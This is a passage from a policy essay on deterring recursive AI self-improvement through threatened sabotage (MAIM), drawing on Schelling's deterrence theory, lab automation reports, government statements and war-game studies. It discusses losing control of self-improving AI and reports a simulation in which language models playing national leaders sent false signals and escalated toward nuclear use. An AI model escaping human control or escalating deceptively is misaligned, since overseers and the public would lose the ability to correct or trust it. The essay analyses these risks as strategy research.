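Hendrycks and Khoja's second example is the law, which often uses deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable". They argue that people still manage to obey such laws, whereas tax law, which spells out far more, is particularly fragile. But drivers and doctors learn what "reasonable" means from courts, which publish decisions that bind both parties. No court could tell the United States and China how much automation was reasonable, so the first sign that one of them had gone too far might be an attack on a data centre.

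Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer. If talks have failed to show a rival what is unacceptable, escalating early with a mild act of sabotage can show it that it has gone too far. For this to work, the rival must realise that someone attacked it and understand why. A covert operation that looks like faulty hardware would slow the project without teaching its owners anything. This requirement is in tension with their other claim that deterrence can work even if nobody can attribute the sabotage. Unattributed attacks could make AI development seem riskier in general, but they would be a poor way to show a rival which part of it to avoid.

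Schelling distrusted the advice to "keep the enemy guessing". If a government hides whether it would choose to respond, its opponent may guess that it would rather not, especially if the opponent advances in "moderate bites". A laboratory that automates one task at a time advances this way. For Schelling, the useful uncertainty is about whether events will stay under control, and keeping a trigger secret doesn't create it.

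An unclear trigger also gives a laboratory little incentive to hold back at each small step, as it did for the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment when the threshold for catastrophe could lie anywhere in a wide range. Automating one more task adds little to the risk of attack, so the laboratory can always justify the next one.

The critics worry more that states will misread each other. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the original MAIM proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In a passage Mazarr quotes in his later essay, they argued that neither side would know when the other's AI development had become critical, and that each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If the trigger is vague, a state might cross it unknowingly, and its rival might take this for deliberate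 defiance.

Schelling models this fear more exactly in the chapter after his discussion of chance. Two players each do best if neither attacks, but each has a known probability of attacking anyway, through error or irrationality. Each player gets 1 if neither attacks, h for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack at once, and −h if caught by surprise.

Schelling found that both players hold back as long as both probabilities are below 1 − h, and that above this limit both attack for certain. He had expected the probability of war to rise gradually as each side's fear increased the other's.

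Let h be the value of a successful surprise attack relative to peace, which is worth 1. If h is 0.5, raising one player's chance of a mistaken attack from 20% to 40% changes neither player's choice, but raising it to 60% makes both attack. If h is 0.9, both attack once that chance passes 10%. A vague red line might therefore seem harmless for years and then fail suddenly. It would be most dangerous where states expected a large advantage from sabotaging first.

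Hendrycks and Khoja would answer, as they do to other warnings about escalation, that the race itself creates these dangers. The continuing talks they favour would also reduce the chance of misreading. But if the talks succeed, the vague limit becomes a clear one, and the incentive to rush past it may return.

### Does sabotage leave anything to chance?

Schelling was trying to explain how states could use a threat that nobody would carry out deliberately. A threat of mild sabotage is believable without that explanation because the act itself is attractive. Corrupting a rival's training run might have little downside for the saboteur, and Hendrycks and Khoja think states would have good reason to do it.

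*Threading the Needle* (2025) offers a closer comparison, with a theory of conventional military threats against nuclear-armed opponents. It argues that the threatening state needs an option that can succeed without reaching the level of escalation it wants to avoid. A cyberattack that stopped a recursion and led to nothing worse would qualify. But under what the article calls the power-risk tradeoff, actions that put more pressure on the target also raise the risk of escalation. If cyberattacks failed, a state might have to choose between accepting the recursion and bombing data centres in a nuclear power's homeland.

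At that point Schelling's logic does apply. Unintended escalation would create a shared risk of nuclear war, which neither government would want and neither could be sure of preventing.

This danger may protect the state it was meant to deter, though. Schelling distinguishes between deterring an opponent from starting something and compelling it to stop. A driver who parks across a road leaves the next driver to decide whether to collide. To make the parked driver move, the second driver must threaten to crash on purpose, which is harder to believe. Once a recursion is under way, the state running it is in the parked driver's position, and its rival has to take the step that might start a war. Fear of escalation could then discourage the sabotage more than it discouraged the recursion.

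A deterring state could avoid this by creating some of the danger in advance. It might give cyber commanders standing authority to disrupt suspicious projects, so that national leaders would not have to approve every attack. The rival could then no longer count on those leaders to hold back at the last minute. But the leaders would also give up some control over a possible war, which might begin with an attack based on mistaken intelligence.

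Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), argue that leaders can keep the final choice and still leave something to chance. They were answering Powell, who argued in 1985 that if leaders are rational and escalation stays under control, nobody will choose the last, suicidal step, so nothing is left to chance. They reply that leaders don't always choose rationally, and they identify three sources of danger: accidents, leaders' limited control over their own emotions, and leaders' limited control over other people.

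During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane flew into Soviet airspace by mistake, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Neither event forced Kennedy or Khrushchev to escalate, but each had to decide how to respond without being sure that the other would stay calm.

The same could happen with sabotage. Suppose a cooling system failed at a Chinese laboratory during a dispute over recursion. Chinese leaders would have to decide whether American agents had caused the failure, and American leaders would wonder what the Chinese would conclude. Pauly and McDermott developed their theory for crises between states with secure nuclear forces, and caution that it may not apply elsewhere. A confrontation between the United States and China over AI could become such a crisis, but a quiet campaign of computer intrusions might never become one.

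### Loss of control as the uncontrolled danger

The people who start a recursion could also lose control of it. This danger fits Schelling's description better than sabotage does, because it would threaten both sides and no one could be sure of preventing it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of losing control is especially high during a recursion, when AI systems would have broad freedom to design their successors with little human oversight.

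The danger of losing control might also discourage haste. In the monthly-risk example, suppose losing control would do five times as much harm as being sabotaged, and only the sprint is rushed enough to risk losing control. If a completed sprint had a 12% chance of escaping control, its expected harm would match the slow project's, even though the sprint was much less likely to be sabotaged.

But the state conducting the recursion, rather than the state trying to deter it, creates this risk, and may not believe the risk is real. Schelling notes that a danger of inadvertent war may exist whether or not governments recognise it. A danger can't deter a government that doesn't recognise it. A government confident in its safety methods would go ahead, while its more worried rival would bear the same risk.

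A reckless government could exploit the danger by threatening to start an unsafe recursion unless its rival made concessions. Kristofer Seibt, a US Army strategist, mentions a similar reversal in an August 2026 essay on Taiwan for the Army War College. He argues that the risk of uncontrolled escalation might deter a Chinese attack even if American promises to intervene seem doubtful. But he adds that some analysts expect China to use the same tactic by threatening to strike the American homeland. He concludes that such deterrence is "deeply unsatisfying" because it depends so heavily on what Chinese leaders believe. It will not restrain them if they think they can manage the escalation.

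### The Berlin memo and the conflict with stability

In July 1961 John F. Kennedy was deciding how to respond to Soviet pressure on West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. Schelling sent him a memo called "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis". He assumed that a threat of all-out nuclear war was not believable, and that using nuclear weapons to win a local battle would achieve little. He advised the United States to use them, if at all, to show the Soviet Union that the risk of general war had risen, and called destroying the target "incidental to the message".

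McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, noted that the memo had made a "deep impression" on Kennedy. Paul Nitze, who feared that each demonstration would invite a larger one, called the exercise "a mug's game". His objection also applies to a ladder of sabotage. A state that damages one data centre to send a message must expect a reply, and its rival may decide it is more sensible to disable as much of the attacker's AI infrastructure as it can.

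In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Francis Gavin uses the memo to show a conflict within Schelling's thought. Around the same time, Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which advised the superpowers to reduce the danger of a war that neither wanted. In his work on coercion, however, Schelling advised states to exploit that danger. Gavin argues that only the first of these goals is stabilising, and that American policy pursued both.

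Schelling could answer that a government may want little risk in ordinary times and some risk when its opponent misbehaves. That is consistent in theory, but it requires the government to finely control a risk that is useful partly because it is not fully controlled. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *'We Haven’t Got But One More Day'*, explain that the risk in brinkmanship must be high enough to deter the adversary and low enough for the threatener to accept. They argue that both sides lost control of the risk in the Cuban missile crisis, the classic example of the strategy.

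Gavin also blames Schelling's ideas for helping inspire the American bombing of North Vietnam. Schelling's friend John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, helped plan a campaign of measured bombing to persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The bombing was meant to send signals and change incentives, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect early sabotage to do. North Vietnam did not give in as the planners had hoped. One failure does not show that gradual pressure never works, but North Vietnam's leaders cared intensely about the outcome, and a government racing for superintelligence probably would too.

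The history behind the theory is also disputed. Gavin finds little evidence that accidents or inadvertent escalation have been the main causes of modern wars. Strategists of Schelling's generation relied heavily on the idea that military timetables had forced Europe into war in 1914, but most historians now describe a deliberate political process. If wars seldom begin by accident, a determined state may discount the danger that a clash over AI would run out of control. The record of nuclear crises is less reassuring, because there have been few of them and some involved alarming accidents.

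MAIM contains the same conflict between stability and coercion, because its proposals for communication and verification would make each government's actions easier to interpret. Suppose two governments set up a hotline, and one uses it to explain that a fire at a data centre was an accident. The call would make war less likely, but it would also remove some of the uncertainty that might have discouraged either government from starting a recursion.

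## How governments and AI developers now treat automated AI research

Neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage a recursion, either at a fixed line or by gradually raising the risk. Their recent conduct therefore can't show how a rival would react to a declared line, but it can show whether anyone is pursuing automated AI research without a threat drawing attention to it, and whether governments have begun to treat full automation as a natural place to stop.

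### Developers' stated goals

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it would have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, reports that the company met this goal. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

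In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop. The startup aims to speed up machine-learning research and eventually automate it, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

Goals for automated AI research are already public, so a declared red line would tell a rival little about how valuable recursion might be. OpenAI announced its dates some months after Hendrycks named recursion as an example of a red line, but no government had made any threat by then. OpenAI's stated reasons are that it expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper, help with alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and produce defences against dangerous AI agents.

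OpenAI's target also falls just short of the proposed line, because its automated researcher would still work under human supervision. The company could meet its 2028 goal without crossing the line, and would then have much of what it needed to cross it. A declared line might protect this kind of preparation, although OpenAI is doing it without one.

OpenAI does not commit itself to the last step, rapid recursive self-improvement. It writes that the benefits of automated research don't necessarily make this step worth pursuing, and that the decision must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published the same day. Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that Pachocki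 hopes for a slowdown.

OpenAI keeps building while its chief scientist hopes for a slowdown. It may be like a state in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, which would stop if it could count on the others to stop, or it may want to reassure the public. Its statements are not enough to tell which, because OpenAI would benefit from sounding cautious in either case.

### How much of the research is automated

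Kahn reports that AI agents at OpenAI now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, this would amount to four times the research staff. OpenAI warns that research has many other bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably lag behind measures of agents' activity. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In an update on 18 November, OpenAI described a "jagged frontier", meaning its agents still perform much better at some parts of research than others.

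Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and it attributed one Gemini 4 model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

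On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper describes the approach as using AI systems to help scientists design, train, debug and improve later systems. Hendrycks and Khoja would call that AI-assisted research, so the interview doesn't mean that Google had started a recursion in their sense. But Kavukcuoglu's claim is in some tension with the October finding of no significant speed-up.

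The loose use of "recursive self-improvement" is a problem for anyone drafting a red line. If China threatened to sabotage it, Kavukcuoglu's remarks would sound like an admission that Google had crossed the line. Google would still be permitted to continue under a threat that covered only fully automated research. Only about one code change in eight needed no human help in October, and that figure leaves out other parts of research, such as deciding what to study and judging the results.

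Even people with good access to an AI laboratory struggle to measure how far it has automated its research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

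A foreign intelligence service would only need to determine whether people still direct the research, but it would have to do so without Anthropic's cooperation. The redactions also show that companies already have commercial reasons to hide how they automate research, so growing secrecy would be poor evidence that a government was preparing to cross the line.

Specialists disagree about how dangerous this stage is. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers on competition between the United States and China, examines whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. Kreps, one of the contributors, thinks the ambiguous period is more dangerous. If that is right, governments could face the greatest danger well before anyone crossed the recursion line.

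### What the United States and China have declared

American developers are ahead, so China has more reason than the United States to threaten sabotage. The closest it has come is a warning about the technology in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published there in November 2026, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever more capable AI, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

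The essay matters because Qiushi reflects the views of the party's leadership far more than an academic journal would. But its warning that AI could harm everyone is not a threat to attack an American data centre. China's economic planning agency also promised that month to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, rules that would govern AI within China.

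Donald Trump's statements on AI varied over the same months. On 14 September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

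None of these statements sets a limit on automated research for China or for American companies. The last statement would also make an American red line harder for Chinese officials to believe, because they would have to trust Washington to restrain OpenAI in 2028.

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The two governments could use that channel to discuss a limit on automated AI research. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, hosts a text arguing that AI safety belongs on the agenda of high-level meetings. Its examples of cross-border dangers are cyber operations, biological research, autonomous military systems and disinformation, and do not include automated AI research. Schelling thought that even inconclusive talks could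 strengthen a limit, but the negotiators would have to discuss that limit.

Mazarr's view that neither government seems to fear a sudden, decisive moment now needs some revision. An essay in Qiushi, a leading party journal, has described an intelligence explosion as a possible danger to humanity, and Trump has named a task force after superintelligence. But neither shows that a government expects its rival to gain permanent dominance overnight. The essay warned of a disaster that everyone would share, and Trump worried about falling far behind, which can happen gradually.

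MAIM relies on each government's fear that its rival will succeed. Fear of a disaster that would hurt both countries gives them a better reason to accept a common limit, though Tan's model shows how that fear can fail to restrain either government.

The closest thing to an agreed line comes from scientists. In 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing declared that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. The statement binds no government and does not mention sabotage as a penalty. It also limits what an AI system may do by itself, while MAIM concerns what a state may order. A government that ordered a recursion could say it had given explicit approval, so only the requirement for human assistance could rule the recursion out.

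### Researchers' doubts about red lines

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked AI researchers about limits of this kind. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The rest came from nonprofits and other parts of industry.

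Twenty of the 25 participants called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. That figure is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, because the interviewers looked for people who had published or presented work on related subjects and recruited ten of the 25 through personal networks and other participants' recommendations. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and an AI model sorted participants' positions for the charts. The interviews are more useful for understanding participants' reasons than for estimating how common those reasons are.

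Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all supported some form of transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research. Even supporters of red lines saw difficulties in writing one. A forecaster at a nonprofit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger.

Suppose governments banned any AI system that scored above 90% on a test of research skill. Inspectors could check the score, but a laboratory might start recursive self-improvement with many copies of a system that scored 85%, while another system might pass 90% and change very little. A rule of "no fully automated AI research" tracks the danger more closely, but compliance is much harder to measure. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments favoured a threshold that everyone could locate, and these interviews suggest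 that governments might get one only by restricting the wrong thing.

Participants also worried about verification. One frontier researcher called it "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Another frontier researcher feared that any threshold set now would look silly later, since AI might reach it with little consequence. A line set too late would be useless when governments needed it. The best argument for a red line came from a former employee of a frontier company, who described it as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

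Nobody quoted in the study objects that a red line would tempt a rival to rush across it. But the interviewers asked about limits that should provoke a big response from developers or governments, without specifying sabotage, so participants had no particular reason to consider a race between states. That they didn't raise the objection is therefore weak evidence against it.

The interviews support the view that automation is attractive even without a threat. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed whether companies would release research-capable models, half expected companies to keep them for their own use and a fifth expected public release. A professor in China predicted that people would become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them "by all means".

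The same professor reported that Chinese users of the social network Weibo thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies cared more about making money from applications. Field and colleagues call their international evidence speculative, and social media users' views are a poor guide to those of officials. Still, the account fits Mazarr's reading of Chinese experts better than it fits Hendrycks and Khoja's view that Chinese analysts are as aware of the stakes as Americans.

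The Qiushi essay appeared more than a year after these interviews. Even if Chinese officials did underestimate recursion in 2025, they would learn less from an American declaration now.

### What simulations have tested

Simulated crises can put players in situations that governments have not yet faced. To test the effect of naming a red line, researchers would need two competing teams with the option of automating their AI research. In a random half of the games, one team would declare that it would sabotage any attempt by the other to do so. The researchers could then compare how often and how quickly the other team automated its research, and what it prepared beforehand, with and without the declaration. None of the exercises below made that comparison, though several bear on parts of the argument.

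RAND has run 52 sessions of crisis exercises about AGI, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, according to Girven, who works on the programme. Each session lasted two hours, so the average was about 13 players. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the players work out how the United States should respond to a crisis. They therefore advise one government, with no rival team to respond to their choices.

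In the *Infinite Potential* scenario (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who believed the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. This fits the timing model, but the players brought those beliefs with them or formed them during the discussion. People who already favoured aggressive policies may also have been more likely to believe in a first-mover advantage, and nobody tested whether a red line would change their beliefs.

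Other games include competing countries. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, held over four years. Afterwards, the facilitators stressed how destabilising AI races were and how much depended on international cooperation.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

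The American team acted against China's AI industry without waiting for a recursion, much as players did in the exercises Abecassis described. This suggests pressure may begin long before any red line. The consequences in the game are less informative than the players' choices, because the moderator decided how much closer Taiwan had come to war.

A mathematical model of the race can also produce early sabotage. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Root (2026) finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome when the states play only once. Such states would attack each other's projects wherever anyone drew the line, so naming recursion as a red line would add little. Root then adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

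*Algorithmic Stability*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, comes closest to the necessary method. In games run in early 2023, players with at least ten years of national security experience responded to a crisis between nuclear powers. CSIS randomly varied what they knew about how far a rival had built AI into its security institutions, and the differences had no observable effect on their strategy. That is some reason to doubt that officials would react strongly to a modest change in a rival's use of AI. But the games did not involve a rival that was about to build superintelligence with AI.

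Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested threats more directly in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), but with language models as the leaders. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing heads of nuclear-armed states. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also publicly signaled their intentions, and these signals could be false. Occasionally an accident made a player's action more escalatory than the one it had chosen, and only that player knew.

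Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. When both sides had credible reputations, conflict sped up. No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. If national leaders behaved this way, making a red line more credible could make a crisis worse.

Human leaders would probably be more careful. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in the tournament are also no longer the most capable, and Payne accepts that such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against how people are known to reason. The tournament also did not include a choice about whether to cross a declared limit on AI research.

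The effect of deadlines may be more relevant to recursion than the threats. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 75% of its games with a time limit and none without one, though each model played only 12 games, so the exact percentages mean little. When it faced defeat at a deadline, it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. A state trying to stop a recursion would also face a deadline, but would not know when it was.

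## Ways of drawing the line that reduce the reward for crossing it

Sprinting across a red line benefits a state only if it can finish before its rivals respond and then keep what it has won. Besides choosing whether to name recursion as the line, a government that wants to discourage a sprint can therefore put the line somewhere else, change what follows a crossing, or give its rival more to gain by stopping. In the timing model, these changes affect how long the sprint takes, how quickly rivals respond, the size of the prize, how much a state loses if it is stopped, and the value of waiting.

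### An earlier trigger

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give figures for the kind of early line that MIRI prefers. Under their draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside a monitored site. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, while frontier training takes thousands of chips.

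A state that crossed this line would have gained very little, because it would still have to train a much better model, automate its research and complete a recursion. If these steps took at least a year, rivals who needed six months to respond would always be in time, provided they noticed the crossing. If the same rivals started responding only when a six-month recursion began, they would be too late 63% of the time.

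States must give up more to stop at an early line than at a late one. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. In the timing model, such losses reduce the value of waiting. If that value fell from 20 to zero, the threshold for crossing would drop from 0.5 to 0.375, as it did with false alarms. An early line therefore has to be easier to police than a late one to deter equally well.

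A limit on training computation is also less closely tied to the danger. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, so Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit. DeepSeek's R1 had already used about four times that much computation. Governments can't deter a rival from crossing a line that its companies crossed years ago, so they would first have to agree to stop, and perhaps to go back below the limit.

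*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that states could lengthen the time needed to complete a banned system by dismantling data centres and chip plants, much as navies scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. If AI systems that could automate research already existed, states might have to delete those too. It would be difficult to confirm that a rival had deleted every copy.

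A fixed limit on training computation also allows more capable systems as methods improve. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run at the limit would achieve what takes 27 times as much computation today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, though inspectors would find that research much harder to detect than chips. *Against racing to AGI* expects that progress beyond the current frontier will eventually stop requiring large data centres. An early line based on computing power may gain several years, but probably not a permanent margin of safety.

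### Several lines with graded responses

A single line with a severe penalty can give a state that has crossed it a reason to keep going. Suppose a laboratory commits a small violation, and its government expects the full penalty of 60 even if the work stops at once. Stopping is then worth −40, the 20 from waiting minus the penalty, and the state does better to continue if it has more than a 12.5% chance of finishing first. If the penalty for a small violation were 15, stopping would be worth 5, and the state would need a 41% chance of finishing first for continuing to be worthwhile.

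Criminal law grades its sentences for a similar reason. If robbery carried the same sentence as murder, a robber would have less reason to leave witnesses alive.

Barnett and Scher recommend avoiding large jumps in the severity of the response and giving states clear ways to de-escalate. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives an example of a very mild first step, though for American companies rather than a foreign rival. The government would specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and past that threshold it would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. A state could ask the same of a rival before resorting to sabotage. The rival's laboratories would keep their chips and staff, so complying would hurt them less than losing the project.

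But a state may decide that crossing the line is worth a mild penalty. After Syria's small sarin attacks, the United States promised the rebels more help, and a much larger attack followed. Graded sabotage could also use up a state's milder options. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that states will run out of ways to sabotage each other as they strengthen their defences. A government that used its best cyberattacks as early warnings might have only missiles left when a recursion began.

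A series of responses also takes time. If a government needed three weeks to carry out each of four responses and judge its effect, the sequence would take 12 weeks, which could be too slow for a recursion lasting two months. Most of the lines would therefore have to come before recursion, when governments would still have time to start with mild responses. Officials on both sides would then have to identify and remember several limits, and the lines would lose some of the simplicity that makes a focal point work.

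### Consequences that continue after the crossing

The finish-line objection assumes that the threat expires once a state has completed its recursion. Its rivals could try to extend the threat beyond that point with trade sanctions, a refusal to supply chips, or attacks on assets unrelated to AI. *Against racing to AGI* treats severe economic sanctions as a baseline for enforcing AI agreements, but argues that enforcement would have to be very strong. MIRI also thinks that MAIM would probably have to threaten broader punishment.

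Punishment that continues after a state wins makes winning worth less. If it reduces the value of winning from 100 to 60, the chance of finishing first that a state needs for crossing to be worthwhile rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and a state with a 0.63 chance no longer crosses. If it reduces the value to 20, winning is worth no more than waiting, so no gamble is worthwhile.

A state would have to carry out the punishment when it may be at its weakest, with no credible second strike, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Wildeford and Delaney doubt MAIM partly because of uncertainty about the ability to retaliate. Even a government that could still retaliate might prefer to seek good terms from the winner, since punishment would not undo the result.

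A threat of continuing punishment is more believable if dominance arrives long after recursive self-improvement, because the winner would still need foreign suppliers, customers and allies in the meantime. IAPS's Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets a state get its way from one that lets it do so with negligible harm to itself. A state with only the first kind might still lose cities if it attacked a nuclear power. Continuing punishment therefore works best in less extreme futures, where the original fear of permanent defeat is also weaker.

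States might put something at risk in advance instead of relying on later retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One idea is for the United States to place assets in escrow, which it would recover only if it kept its promise. Two states could do the same for a red line, and if one crossed it, the other could collect without having to win a fight. But Patell and Guest warn that sums that seem enormous today might look trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.

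Punishment also needs an end point, so that a state that has crossed the line has a reason to stop. But its rivals could hardly confirm that it had destroyed every copy of its models, so they might never feel safe enough to lift sanctions.

### Tripwires for data centres

A military *tripwire* is a force too small to defeat an attack, stationed where an attacker would have to harm it, which would make it hard for the force's government not to respond. Altman argues that tripwires are often the best tool for deterring faits accomplis and that a clear declaratory policy is "no panacea". The precedent is West Berlin, though South Korea in 1950 is a cautionary case.

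Altman adds that deploying a tripwire can itself be a provocation, or even a fait accompli. He regards the lack of Japanese troops on the Senkaku Islands, which China claims, as a serious vulnerability, but thinks Japan is losing its chance to send them as China grows stronger. Governments that wanted tripwires against a recursion would likewise have to install them well before one looked imminent.

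In the timing model, a tripwire shortens the time leaders take to decide on a response. It also makes them less likely to back out. The garrisons in Berlin stood on ground that their own side held, but a tripwire for a recursion would probably have to be inside the rival's data centres, with the rival's permission. MIRI points out a circularity in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which expects the threat of sabotage to win access for inspectors, even though a government can't tell when to carry out the threat without inspectors.

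If states did agree to inspections, the inspectors might partly serve as a tripwire. Scher and colleagues would initially give them continuing physical access to AI chips. Expelling them would be an unmistakable act, unlike removing the last human researcher from a project, so it would alert other states. But a government can expel inspectors without hurting them, so their own governments would be under less pressure to respond than if soldiers had died.

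Barnett and Scher ask for a more drastic option, a "palatable and viable version" of putting bombs under each other's data centres. One version might be a switch that let each state cut the power to the other's AI chips, which would bring the response time close to zero. But it would also give each side a tempting first move in any crisis, even one unrelated to AI. Hackers might find the switch, and the state hosting it could secretly disconnect it before starting a recursion.

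A government could also automate its response. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating decisions to launch nuclear weapons. A similar system for sabotage would act even if leaders lost their nerve, but nobody could stop it from acting on a false alarm.

IAPS's Delaney makes a more modest proposal to help MAIM work, suggesting that data centres be built far from military and civilian infrastructure. An attack would then kill fewer people and carry less risk of escalation. This would make the threat easier to believe, though it would not force anyone to respond. But each government would be making its own data centres easier to attack, and neither is likely to do so alone.

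### Public and private declarations

A leader who makes a public threat and fails to carry it out may lose support at home and credibility abroad. These losses, which political scientists call *audience costs*, give a public declaration some weight. Patell and Guest describe private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk" because a government loses nothing by making them, and private threats have the same weakness.

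Two of the earlier cases show the difference between private and public warnings. Reagan warned Zia about enrichment in a private letter, which made it easier for Washington to overlook Pakistan's violation. Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union about missiles in Cuba, and had much less room to tolerate them when they appeared.

Publicity also puts the other side's prestige at stake. IAPS's Delaney expects some Americans would see giving in to Chinese threats of sabotage as weak, even if negotiation served American interests. The US government might avoid looking weak by saying it was slowing down because of its own safety worries, but that explanation would be hard to sustain if China had just issued a public ultimatum. A private warning makes stopping less humiliating, and so raises the value of waiting.

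Communicating the red line privately might also avoid drawing attention to recursive self-improvement among rivals who had underestimated it. This benefit looks small now that OpenAI has published a target date for an automated researcher. A better reason to keep the line private is to spare the rival's pride.

A limit can be kept too secret, though. *Against racing to AGI* borrows a warning from the history of nuclear security that someone always fails to get the word. A laboratory director or new minister who had never heard of the limit could cross it in good faith, and the government that had warned against crossing it might take this for defiance.

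A government could announce publicly that it would treat a foreign recursion as a threat to its security, then explain privately what evidence it would look for and how it would respond. The announcement would commit it to doing something without giving the public or other states an exact target, though the commitment might be weak. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Voters might be just as forgiving if a leader failed to carry out a threat about research they could not see.

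### Assurances for a state that stops

A threat to attack a state if it crosses a line implies a promise to leave it alone if it doesn't. A state that doubts this promise gains little by stopping short of the line. It may fear that its rival will sabotage the research it is still allowed to do, or start its own recursion and use the results against it.

The promise not to sabotage permitted research is the easier one to make credible. A state can see whether its data centres keep working, and it can resume preparations if the centres are attacked. Unexplained failures would still cause trouble, but neither side has to trust the other indefinitely.

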